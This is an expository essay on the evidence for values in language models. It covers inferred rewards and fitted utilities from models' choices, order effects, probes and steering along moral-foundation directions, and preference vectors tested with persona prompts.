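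### Many rewards for the same behaviour

More than one reward can also fit the same behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, and pointed out that a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Their set-up had no entropy bonus, but adding one does not remove the problem. If we double β in the film case and also double both rewards, to −0.45 and −3.22, the model still answers "wrong" 80 per cent of the time. So we can't tell from the answers alone whether the difference between the rewards is large and β is high, or both are smaller.

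Rewards can also move around within an answer. Rafailov and colleagues use a result that Ng and others proved in 1999: the optimal policy stays the same if we change the reward at each step to

new reward = old reward + Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where Φ here is any function of the text so far. Suppose a model writes its answer in two steps, each with a reward of 1. If Φ is 0 at the beginning, 5 after the first step and 0 at the end, the two rewards become 6 and −4. They still add up to 2. On the first version the model values both steps equally, and on the second it loves the opening and hates the verdict, but it writes the same thing.

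Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann extended this problem in 2018. People make mistakes, so we can't infer what they want from what they do without assuming something about how well they pursue it. Behaviour depends on both a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. A model that condemns the film-goer might value condemning her and choose the answer that best fits its values. It might instead value approving of her and always choose the answer that fits its values worst, or it might have no values and follow a fixed habit.

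The second account seems absurd and looks more complicated than the first, but simplicity is not enough to rule out accounts like it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. To rule them out, we need assumptions that do not come from the behaviour. For a neural network, some of these could come from looking inside it, which is easier than looking inside a person.

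### Why a good fit is still informative

The fitted utilities in *Utility Engineering* are much less flexible than the logarithm trick. They use 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, to cover 124,750 possible pairs. They therefore can't fit every possible pattern of choices, as a list with a separate number for each pair could.

Suppose a model picks falling poverty over a kayak 84 per cent of the time and a kayak over a government shutdown 84 per cent of the time, and that all three variances are 0.5. The means in each pair must then be 1 apart, so the means for falling poverty and the shutdown are 2 apart. We can predict that the model will pick falling poverty over the shutdown 98 per cent of the time, even though nobody has asked it to compare them. If it picks each about half the time, this simple account is wrong. Small models often produce cycles, so this kind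 of failure is a real possibility.

Success shows that the choices follow a single ranking, but not what the model ranks the options by. It might score each description by how cheerful it sounds, or by how often people on the internet say they want such things. Any single, fairly stable score would keep cycles rare and predict new choices. It would do less well on the lotteries unless the model also averaged the scores, so the lottery results narrow the possible explanations somewhat.

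Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. We would expect this if the models had learned what people commonly prefer. The models could have adopted those preferences as their own or could be reporting them, and their pairwise choices would look the same either way.

### Can a restated reward be useful?

A defender of rewards inferred from a model's behaviour can cite practical results. *Generalist Reward Models: Found Inside Large Language Models*, published in 2025, argues that every model trained to predict text already contains a general-purpose reward, called *endogenous* because it comes from within the model. The paper recovers this reward from the logits by a method related to the identity above. It reports that the reward scores answers better than a model asked to act as a judge, and sometimes better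 than a reward model trained for the purpose. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, further training on this reward can improve the original model.

A restatement of a model's behaviour can still improve that behaviour. A chatbot builds its single answer token by token, and an early slip can spoil the rest. The logits contain information about all the answers it could have given, so a score based on them for the whole answer can help correct such slips. But a useful score need not be an explanation, just as tide tables were useful without explaining the tides, and the practical gains do not identify any part of the model that does the valuing.

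Noam Razin and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion in the same year about a slightly different kind of reward. They compared *implicit* reward models, which calculate a score from the probabilities a language model gives to the words of an answer, with *explicit* ones, which add a small scoring component on top of the model's activations. The two kinds can share the same training data and underlying network, but the implicit ones often generalised worse. Razin and colleagues found that this was because they relied more heavily on superficial features of the wording.

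This might happen in the film case because "That was wrong" and "She shouldn't have done that" express nearly the same verdict in words with different probabilities, so a score built from those probabilities may reward one and not the other. Razin and colleagues trained their implicit reward models on preferences, whereas the endogenous reward needs no such training, so their result does not refute the practical claims. But it does make it risky to treat a reward of this kind as the model's view of right and wrong, which should not change when a verdict is reworded.

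### Order effects and indifference

Whatever we fit to a model's forced choices, the choices themselves can depend on how the question is presented. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines a claim that OpenAI's reasoning models give more utilitarian verdicts about trolley and footbridge dilemmas than its other models. It cites earlier findings that changes in formatting can shift a model's answers by up to 76 percentage points, and that reordering the answers can shift results by 13 to 75 per cent. Asking "Should I...?" can also trigger flattery or a refusal. A study that uses only one prompt therefore can't separate the model's moral outlook from its reaction to the prompt.

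Mazeika and colleagues found order effects too. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They argue that a model forced to choose expresses indifference this way. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. They add that averaging over both orders makes the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

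The example of the car is persuasive, because a model that ignored the content would not have changed its answer at the right prices. But a habit of answering "A" can also hide a preference. Suppose a model would choose the car 73 per cent of the time if position didn't matter, which corresponds to a preference of 1 logit. Suppose also that labelling an option "A" adds 3 logits in its favour. The model will choose the car 98 per cent of the time when the car is A, and 12 per cent of the time when it is B. The average is 55 per cent. Averaging removes the bias towards "A", but it can also make a real preference look almost like indifference.

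### What the question means to the model

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request, relabelling the options and placing the question inside long software logs. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's rankings stayed much the same. These checks cover superficial changes well, but they all keep the same basic question.

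That question is ambiguous. The prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model could interpret the question as being about which news it would prefer to hear. If option A is that 600 people in one country survive a terminal illness, and option B is that 500 people in another country do, nothing in the prompt implies that the 500 die if the model chooses A. News about different countries may also suggest different things about the rest of the world.

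In one informal rerun, each option also listed the people who would die, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. The paper's side replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so different utilities are to be expected. They also conceded that a model has no single utility function, and that letting models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to one for one.

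This defence of the fits is reasonable, but it weakens the explanation. If the utilities change with the wording and the time spent thinking, we need to know which utilities apply before we can use them to explain a verdict. A defender who chooses the utilities after seeing the verdict is doing the same thing as the researcher who kept adjusting the harm ratings in Hypothesis B.

### Newer models and real tasks

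Two groups tested the approach on newer models in 2026. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The choices were about policies and about which lives to save, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. The central finding that models' choices are coherent therefore holds up well.

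Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. They compared entries written for an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking with entries written for one near the bottom. A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

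| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urgent request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote. Even when they could save 1,000 lives, the models wrote no better than in a competition with nothing at stake. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges noticed.

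This is strong evidence against describing the utilities as goals that drive whatever a model does, but weaker evidence against the idea that they underlie its judgements. A human translator may care a great deal about curing malaria and still translate a contract no better when the fee goes to a malaria charity. The results for harmful outcomes show that what the sponsor would fund can affect the writing. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may come from that training rather than from a general ranking of outcomes.

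Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave choices more direct consequences by having 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had picked. The models tended to avoid long versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, more than long versions of creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. All 20 also tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement. These and requests for product recommendations were among the least popular kinds of question.

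Such a preference might help explain why a model answered "it depends" rather than "wrong" in the film case, but not why it was stricter about the film than about the rescue.

Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle on the questions. However, some of the weaker models strongly tended to choose the option in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On a separate set of professional tasks, the correlation without them was weak (−0.25) and could easily have been due to chance.

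Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include all the models, because a model that contradicts itself is incoherent whether or not position caused the contradiction. This is hard to reconcile with Mazeika and colleagues' reply about order effects. If always answering "A" expresses indifference, it should not count as incoherence. If it does count, averaging it out makes the models look more coherent than they are.

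Wang and colleagues define preferences as "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks", and say that they use the word descriptively. On that definition, a preference for creative work is a label for a pattern of choices. The pattern is worth knowing about, but if we said that a model chose the metaphors because it prefers creative work, we would be restating the pattern without explaining the choice.

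### Choice data and the five tests

Choice data do best on *new predictions*, since fitted utilities predict choices that weren't used to fit them. They can also partly provide *contrast*. If a model chose a car over $1,000 but was undecided between the car and $3,000, we know how much money would have changed its answer, but not which features of the car make the model rank it so highly.

*Independent identification* is harder. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted mean and variance from a model's activations while it read a description of that outcome alone. In larger models, these predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So something in the activations correlates with the later choice before the model has seen the alternative. But the probes were trained on values fitted to the model's own choices, so they would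 pick up any feature that tends to correlate with being chosen, including a cheerful tone in the description.

Choices alone can't meet the test of *difference-making*, which requires changing a component. Mazeika and colleagues changed the utilities of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Its free answers matched its highest-ranked option 36.6 per cent of the time before this training and 30.0 per cent after. That suggests the free answers and the forced choices have something in common. However, the training worked by correcting the model's answers and could alter weights throughout most of the network, so it does not show that any particular part was responsible for the change.

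*Decomposition* is largely missing too. A utility function assigns each outcome a number but doesn't show how that number was reached. The lottery results are a partial exception because they fit a process that weighs outcomes by their probabilities. However, a different process could produce the same averages.

We could avoid much of the circularity by fitting utilities to a model's choices between outcomes, such as a sick friend spending the afternoon alone, a woman enjoying a film and a child surviving an accident. We could then use these utilities in Hypothesis B in place of the human ratings of harm and benefit, and predict the model's verdicts on the broken promises without having looked at any verdicts. Correct predictions across many new cases would be evidence that the model's ranking of outcomes is related to its judgements of acts.

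Explanations based on fitted utilities could also turn out to be wrong. A model might consistently rank five survivors above one and still call it wrong for Frank to push the man off the footbridge. Its utilities for the outcomes would be coherent, but something else would have to explain the verdict.

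## Evidence from reading moral concepts in a model's activations

A model's activations must carry whatever leads it to condemn Frank while preferring five survivors to one, so researchers can look for it there. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on activations, but their approach was circular because the probes predicted utilities fitted to the models' own choices. Yu and colleagues avoided this by starting from short scenes sorted by the five foundations of moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

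The study covered 14 models with between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. They were the *base* and *instruct* versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The base version has only been through pretraining, while the instruct version has also had post-training, in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

### Directions for five foundations

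The scenes were single sentences from a set that psychologists had published. In one, a girl laughs at a classmate who forgets her lines in a school play, which counts as a violation of care. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write more scenes in the same style, and experts checked them. This gave them a little over 200 sentences for each foundation and about as many for a sixth category, *social norms*, which covers breaches of convention such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant (an invented example).

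The care direction is the difference between a model's average last-token activations over the care scenes and over the social-norm scenes. The same calculation gives a direction for each foundation at each layer.

The social-norm scenes serve as a control. Like the care scenes, they show somebody misbehaving, in a sentence of about the same length, so a direction that separates the two sets should not merely register misbehaviour. Yu and colleagues also used a program to score how positive the scenes sounded. The loyalty scenes sounded more positive than the social-norm scenes, and the authority scenes sounded more negative, so the five directions are unlikely to be one direction for unpleasant wording.

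The control assumes that morality and convention are separate domains, an idea from Turiel's work that Kelly and Stich reject for humans. If a model treats bad manners as a mild kind of wrongdoing, subtracting bad manners also removes some of what the model treats as moral.

### The test on Reddit posts

A direction built from tidy sentences might reflect some quirk of those sentences, so Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. They kept only posts with one confident label. They gave each model only the text of a post and computed the activation's score on each direction. They used the labels only afterwards, to check whether posts about care scored higher on the care direction than a comparison group.

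The moral posts scored higher than the comparison posts, but not by much. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations in the seven base models. Authority was the easiest foundation to detect. In the median base model, a randomly chosen authority post outscored a randomly chosen comparison post about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure for loyalty was 56 per cent.

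These figures are consistent. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with centres d standard deviations apart, a labelled post scores higher than one from the other group with probability Φ(d ÷ √2). The median d for authority was 0.39, which gives Φ(0.28), or about 0.61.

Even these results somewhat overstate the separation, because Yu and colleagues report each model only at the layer where it was largest and leave out layers where it was reversed. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, it was reversed in 33 per cent of layers on average. They also describe the comparison group inconsistently, sometimes as posts without the relevant label and sometimes as non-moral posts. A direction could separate labelled posts from non-moral ones by detecting moral content in general, so showing that it is specific to one foundation requires a comparison with posts about other foundations.

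Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable", which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 56 per cent. Still, the directions partly carry over from invented one-line scenes to real online arguments. The last token of a long post may also be a poor place to look for its moral content, so the models could represent the foundations more clearly than this test suggests.

### Before and after post-training

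All seven base models showed some separation for all five foundations, which supports Yu and colleagues' claim that moral concepts already emerge in pretraining.

The effects of post-training differed between model families. Post-training increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. It reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.09 to 0.34, and had little effect in Llama 3.1 70B. Yu and colleagues made these comparisons at the layer where the base model had done best, so some of the apparent losses may be due to chance. The clearest effect was greater consistency across layers. The share of layers in which the separation went in the wrong direction fell from 33 to 4 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 25 to 3 per cent in the 70B model.

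This is some evidence about where a model's moral concepts come from, but predicting text requires a model to keep track of what the text is about. A base model that couldn't tell a post about betrayal from one about cooking would be bad at guessing the next word of either. We would therefore expect pretraining to produce directions like these even in a model with no moral outlook of its own.

### The method finds the categories it was given

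Averaging each of five sets of sentences and subtracting the average of a sixth set always produces five directions. If Yu and colleagues had sorted the scenes by the month in which they took place, the same method would have produced twelve. The Reddit test matters because the directions could have failed it. But even a perfect result would not have shown that a model divides morality into these five parts, and the method could not have discovered another part that nobody had thought of.

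The results go against the theory in one respect, so they do not simply restate it. Moral foundations theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues also built directions for each pair of foundations and measured how well these separated the posts. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models, but fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12.

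Yu and colleagues say that these distances should not be read as a test of whether the theory is true of human beings. Elsewhere they claim that the separate directions support the view that morality has several irreducible parts, rather than the rival view that all moral judgement is about harm. This evidence seems weak, because stories about treason and stories about filth use different words. Any system that can tell subjects apart will separate them, even if it condemns both for the harm they do.

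For four of the models, the researchers also used existing public sparse autoencoders to look for smaller components of each foundation. At every fourth layer, they picked the ten features most closely aligned with each foundation's direction and had GPT-5.1 describe the web pages on which each feature was most active. Some care features responded to descriptions of atrocities and others to advice on children's health. The authority features included ones for government regulations and for job titles containing the word "assistant". The researchers found no feature they could confidently assign to loyalty, which they attribute to the limited number of web pages they searched.

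### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

Yu and colleagues then added the directions to the activations while the models answered a questionnaire on the five foundations, rating each item from 1 to 5. They calculated the average rating from the model's probabilities rather than sampling answers, so a model evenly split between 4 and 5 scored 4.5. They varied the strength of the added direction from −0.2 to 0.2 times the usual length of an activation at that layer.

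In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's rating rose almost linearly as the push increased. However, for each combination the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise among those that met their standard for linearity. The result therefore means that nearly every combination has a suitable layer.

The effects were fairly small. Multiplying the slopes they report by the strongest push gives the change in rating:

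| Model | Slope | Change at a push of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.41 | 0.08 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 1.42 | 0.28 points |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.13 | 0.03 points |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 2.62 | 0.52 points |

Post-training made the Llama and Mistral models easier to steer, but it made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer.

To check for side effects, Yu and colleagues gave 11 of the steered models 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. No model's accuracy fell by more than 2.25 percentage points at a steering strength of 0.2, but one model's fell by 5.2 points at 0.4. Steering with a combination of ten sparse features moved the ratings more than the plain direction did in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also lowered the MMLU score of the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the plain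 direction. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether steering changed how often the models refused requests or produced biased or abusive text.

Here the answers changed when the activations did, but the main results include only the rating for the matching foundation. A direction that made a model choose higher numbers for everything would also score well on this measure.

Another experiment partly addresses this problem. Yu and colleagues steered the models along a direction from authority to care, then gave them a different questionnaire about general values, scored in a way that cancels any overall preference for high ratings. The answers moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, but these cases are not all independent because some of the six value scores are built from others. The researchers also expected the models to describe themselves as more liberal, but only 4 of the 14 did.

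None of these questionnaires tests how a model judges a particular case. A model that gives more weight to care in general might become stricter about the woman who breaks her promise to see a film, or its judgement might stay the same.

### Readable but unused

Suppose an activation has two entries, (a, b), and the rest of the model calculates the score for "wrong" as 2a. The entry b records whether the story mentions a victim. For a story with a = 1 and b = 3, the score is 2, and it stays 2 if we change b to 0, because nothing later in the model uses b. A probe that reads b could still identify every story with a victim.

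The residual stream of a real network has plenty of room to keep information about the words of a story, whether or not any later component uses it.

A probe can also label acts correctly as wrong or not wrong when the model itself doesn't represent wrongness. Suppose we train a probe on a model's activations for stories about theft, lying, gossip and other acts, which people have labelled "wrong" or "not wrong". If the activations only record which act a story is about, a flexible enough probe can learn from the labels that theft is wrong, gossip is not, and so on. It will then label new stories about these acts correctly.

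In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. In their experiments on grammar, they gave each word an arbitrary label, always the same one for the same word. A model can't already represent labels that the experimenters have made up, so a probe can get them right only by learning them. For the moral stories, we could toss a coin for each kind of act and label all its stories "red" or "blue". Hewitt and Liang called the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's *selectivity*. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

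| Probe | Accuracy on "wrong" | Accuracy on "red" | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Simple | 84% | 55% | 29 points |

The flexible probe is more accurate but provides weaker evidence about the model, because it learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as moral ones. The simple probe can hardly learn the arbitrary labels, so its 84 per cent accuracy probably reflects something in the activations. But even this probe could be reading an entry like b, because a control task doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

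Recent studies of moral concepts deal with these problems in other ways. Yu and colleagues used the difference between two averages as each direction, which leaves little room for memorizing a list, and tested the directions on a different kind of text. Other researchers use only linear probes and compare them with a guess made without the activations. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change its activations, as in steering.

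### Ethical theories in a model's reasoning

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used linear probes to look for ethical theories instead of foundations. They had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five theories, including Kantian duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and only about one answer in six had the same leading theory throughout.

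The points were usually spread quite evenly, so a slight shift could count as a change. If one step scores 35 for duty and 30 for consequences, and the next scores 30 and 35, that counts as a complete switch.

For the two models whose activations they could read, Huang and colleagues trained a probe at each of 81 layers to predict how the points for a step would be divided, using the activation at the step's last token. They measured the probes' error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted division matches the actual one. The baseline was a prediction from the step's number alone.

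| Model | Best layer | Probe's error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 0.123 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17 | 0.137 | 0.165 |

The probes reduced the error by 22 and 17 per cent. Twenty-six of Llama's layers did almost as well as layer 63, so the layers with the best results are not special.

However, the model has already written the step when the probe reads the activation. If the step says that the benefits outweigh the costs, those words are in the model's input, and the activation would probably carry some trace of them whatever led the model to write them. The probe may therefore be detecting only what anyone could see in the text. To show that it detects more, it would have to predict the points better than a program that uses only the written words, or predict them before the model starts the step.

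Huang and colleagues also compared the layers where they could read the theories with the layers where steering might work. They added a direction to stored activations and used each layer's probe to estimate how much less often the leading theory would change. The largest reductions were 6.7 per cent at layer 6 in Llama and 8.9 per cent at layer 1 in Qwen. Both layers were far from those where the theories were easiest to read. They call these figures upper bounds because they did not run the rest of the model after adding the direction.

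Steering the two models as they wrote had opposite effects. Before steering, both were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory. Steering increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but reduced it from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama. Only the steered models were compressed to save memory, which could account for some of the difference. So the probes give little help in predicting what an intervention will do.

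### Moral neurons or railway neurons?

A model that reads about a runaway train has to process the train as well as the moral problem. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined which neurons, meaning single units inside a feed-forward block, stood out when that model answered 54 moral prompts. The prompts included 15 versions of the trolley problem with different ways of diverting the train, and 16 in which the people on the tracks differed in traits such as religion, age and wealth.

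They used Transluce, a platform with a machine-written description of each neuron in the model. They counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word from a list that included "moral", "harm", "fairness" and "duty", but excluded 88 neurons where the word had another sense.

About 5 per cent of the neurons listed for each prompt counted as ethical, whatever the type of prompt. But they ranked higher in the trolley prompts, where the first ethical neuron was typically third, compared with ninth in the other prompts. Dasdan and colleagues then checked how much this depended on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. When they stopped counting it as ethical, the first ethical neuron in the trolley prompts was typically sixth or seventh.

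Moral vocabulary in a prompt did not guarantee that ethical neurons ranked highly. When the prompt asked the model to rank Haidt's moral foundations, the highest-ranked ethical neuron was 78th. Many of the most prominent groups of neurons matched the setting, such as railways in the trolley prompts and medicine in a story about a surgeon. A neuron described as responding to someone pulling a lever was among the top five non-ethical neurons in 7 of the 16 prompts that varied the people, all of which mention a lever, but in only 1 of the 15 that varied the mechanism.

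Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that incidental wording might activate certain features and thereby change a verdict even when the moral content stays the same, which they call the *vocabulary trap*. Their study can't test this, because they did not compare differently worded versions of the same moral problem, include any non-moral prompts or change any activations. They also note that medical and legal knowledge may be part of good moral reasoning about a medical or legal case. Similarly, a prominent railway neuron may contribute to the model's prediction of who will die.

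The platform also combines activity from the prompt with activity from the answer. An ethical neuron near the top of the list might therefore have responded to moral words in the model's answer, after the model had reached a verdict.

#### What the descriptions can support

One model generates several descriptions of a neuron from text on which it is unusually active. Another model predicts the neuron's activity from each description, and the platform keeps the one that predicts best. The description is therefore a reasonable summary of what strongly activates the neuron, and searching descriptions is a good way to choose a few candidate neurons from hundreds of thousands.

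A description of the text that activates a neuron is weaker evidence of what the neuron does than of what it responds to, because it leaves out the neuron's effect on later layers. A neuron that responds to the word "harm" might raise the score for "wrong", lower it, or help the model place a comma. Counting moral words in descriptions adds another source of error, because "values" can refer to numbers, and a neuron that matters for judging cruelty may have a description that mentions only hospitals.

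Yu and colleagues had five people check the descriptions that GPT-5.1 had linked to a moral foundation, and these reviewers corrected about 8 per cent of them. Even so, the paper cites one feature of Llama 3.1 8B as an example of tracking emotional distress, while its table labels the same feature "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes". The paper probably gives the wrong feature number, but a reader could not tell which description was right without examining the feature itself. The reviewers also checked only features that GPT-5.1 had called moral, so they would not have caught any moral features it missed.

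### Three things a direction could encode

Calling a direction "care" or "wrongness" leaves open what it represents. It might encode that a text is *about* morality, that *people would condemn* the act described, or that *the model itself condemns* it. These usually go together, but a few cases can separate them:

| Text | About morality? | Would people condemn the act? | Does the model condemn it? |
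|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for bread | no | no | no |
| A woman keeps her promise to visit a sick friend | yes | no | no |
| She breaks the promise to see a film | yes | yes | yes |
| An act that people condemn and the model permits | yes | yes | no |

Every text except the recipe should score high on a direction for moral subject matter. The last two should score high on a direction for what people would condemn, but only the broken promise should score high on a direction for what the model itself condemns. The fourth case, which people would condemn but the model does not, is the hardest to find because developers train models to give answers that people accept. It is also the most important because it separates the model's knowledge of other people's verdicts from whatever produces its own.

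None of the three studies separates all these possibilities. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues used only scenes that violate it, so moral subject matter and human condemnation rose together. They say that their directions encode the presence of a foundation, and that steering towards care changes how "Care-coded" a model's responses are. That description is closest to the first possibility. Their social-norm control rules out a direction that responds equally to any breach of a rule. But people generally condemn a cruel joke more than bad manners, so the control doesn't separate moral subject matter from condemnation. They could have added scenes in which people act kindly, or checked whether crueller scenes got higher scores.

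Steering changed the model's questionnaire ratings, which is slight evidence of a link to its own outlook, but role-playing a caring person would change them too. The probes that Huang and colleagues trained detect which theory a step appeals to, but a step can appeal to duty either to condemn an act or to excuse it. The audit by Dasdan and colleagues used no non-moral prompts, so it can't even show that the neurons it counts as ethical are more active for moral subjects than for others.

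### How far reading can go

Researchers can identify a value module more independently from activations than from choice data, because they can build the care direction from scenes sorted in advance, without knowing any of the model's verdicts.

However, none of the three studies used its readings to predict a model's verdicts. Yu and colleagues predicted the labels that people had given to Reddit posts, and Huang and colleagues predicted another model's reading of a written step. To pass the test of new predictions, an account of a value module would have to predict verdicts, for instance that the model will say "wrong" when the score is above some threshold. Researchers would need to fix the layer and threshold beforehand so that they couldn't pick whichever ones happened to work.

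The sparse features are some help with decomposition. "Atrocity", "children's health" and "government regulation" are simpler than "morality", and none of them is itself a moral judgement. But they are only a list of subjects, and an explanation would also need the procedure by which a model gets from them to "permissible".

A reading can also suggest why a model judged two cases differently. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, the film case scored 5.2 on a direction for wrongdoing and the rescue case scored 0.6. This difference might be why the model condemned one and allowed the other. But the scores might instead differ because one story contains the word "film", while the verdicts depend on something else. We can't tell which explanation is right by reading activations alone, because we need to change the score and see whether the verdict changes.

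## Evidence from changing a model's internal state

To test whether a model uses something in its activations, a researcher can change it and let the rest of the model run. In the earlier example, the activation is (a, b) and the score for "wrong" is 2a, so the second entry is readable but unused. Suppose the model answers "wrong" if this score is above 3 and "permissible" otherwise. The film case produces (3, 1), so the model answers "wrong", and the rescue case produces (0.5, 4), so it answers "permissible".

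In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on one text, stores an activation, and copies it into a run on another text. In *ablation*, the researcher removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. Steering adds a chosen amount. Here is what each would do to the film case:

| Change to the film case | New value of a | Score for "wrong" | Verdict |
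|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | wrong |
| Patching: copy a from the rescue case | 0.5 | 1 | permissible |
| Ablation: set a to zero | 0 | 0 | permissible |
| Steering: subtract 4 from a | −1 | −2 | permissible |

Doing the same things to b would leave the score at 6.

Patching uses a value that the model produces for some text, and shows whether an entry carries the difference between two stories. Ablation shows whether the model depends on the entry, but if nothing changes, another component may have taken over. Steering shows whether raising or lowering the entry changes the verdict, but perhaps no text ever produces a value of −1, and the later layers could respond to it in ways that have little to do with their normal work.

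A researcher can also ablate a direction v of length 1 by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

h' = h − (v·h)v.

In the earlier example, h was (2, 5), v was (0.6, 0.8) and the score was 5.2. Ablating v gives h' = (−1.12, 0.84), which has a score of 0.

### A direction for preferred tasks

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses all these methods, but it studies preferences between tasks rather than moral verdicts. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks and complete the one they chose. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From these choices, the researchers fitted a utility to each task, as in *Utility Engineering*. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations when it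 had read only that task. They call the probe's weights the *preference vector*.

They wanted to know whether this vector is an *evaluative representation*, meaning a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing ice cream as good is evaluative, whereas representing it as cold is descriptive. They set three conditions:

- The representation predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts.
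- Its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.
- Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training entirely, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. A probe could do fairly well just by learning which kinds of task the model likes, so the researchers trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers representing its content. This baseline predicted the utilities less well, and the gap was wider on topics it had not seen.

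#### The evil persona

To change the evaluation while keeping the task the same, Gilg and colleagues told the models to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and gave the model an answer that complied with the request. They then subtracted the probe's score for the harmless version from its score for the harmful one. These are the averages for Gemma at the end of the answer:

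| Probe | Ordinary assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector scored harmful tasks lower for the assistant and higher for Kross, while the encoder scored them lower for both. This suggests that the vector reflects the persona's evaluation and not just the content of the text. But the sign changed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the request in both models, and at the end of the answer in Qwen, the difference shrank but kept its sign. The encoder's difference shrank too, by about two-thirds, so some of the change must be detectable from the text alone.

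A finer test seems more convincing. The researchers wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, which made the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. The probe picked out the matching task from 50 candidates in 36 of 40 comparisons between the two versions on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

A descriptive record that "this character would enjoy this task" might pass this test too, and Gilg and colleagues accept that they did not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. They partly answer the objection with prompts that give the model conflicting preferences. In one, they told the model that it loved mathematics and hated cheese, then gave it a mathematics problem about cheese. These prompts don't specify which preference should take priority, but changes in the probe's score still correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88.

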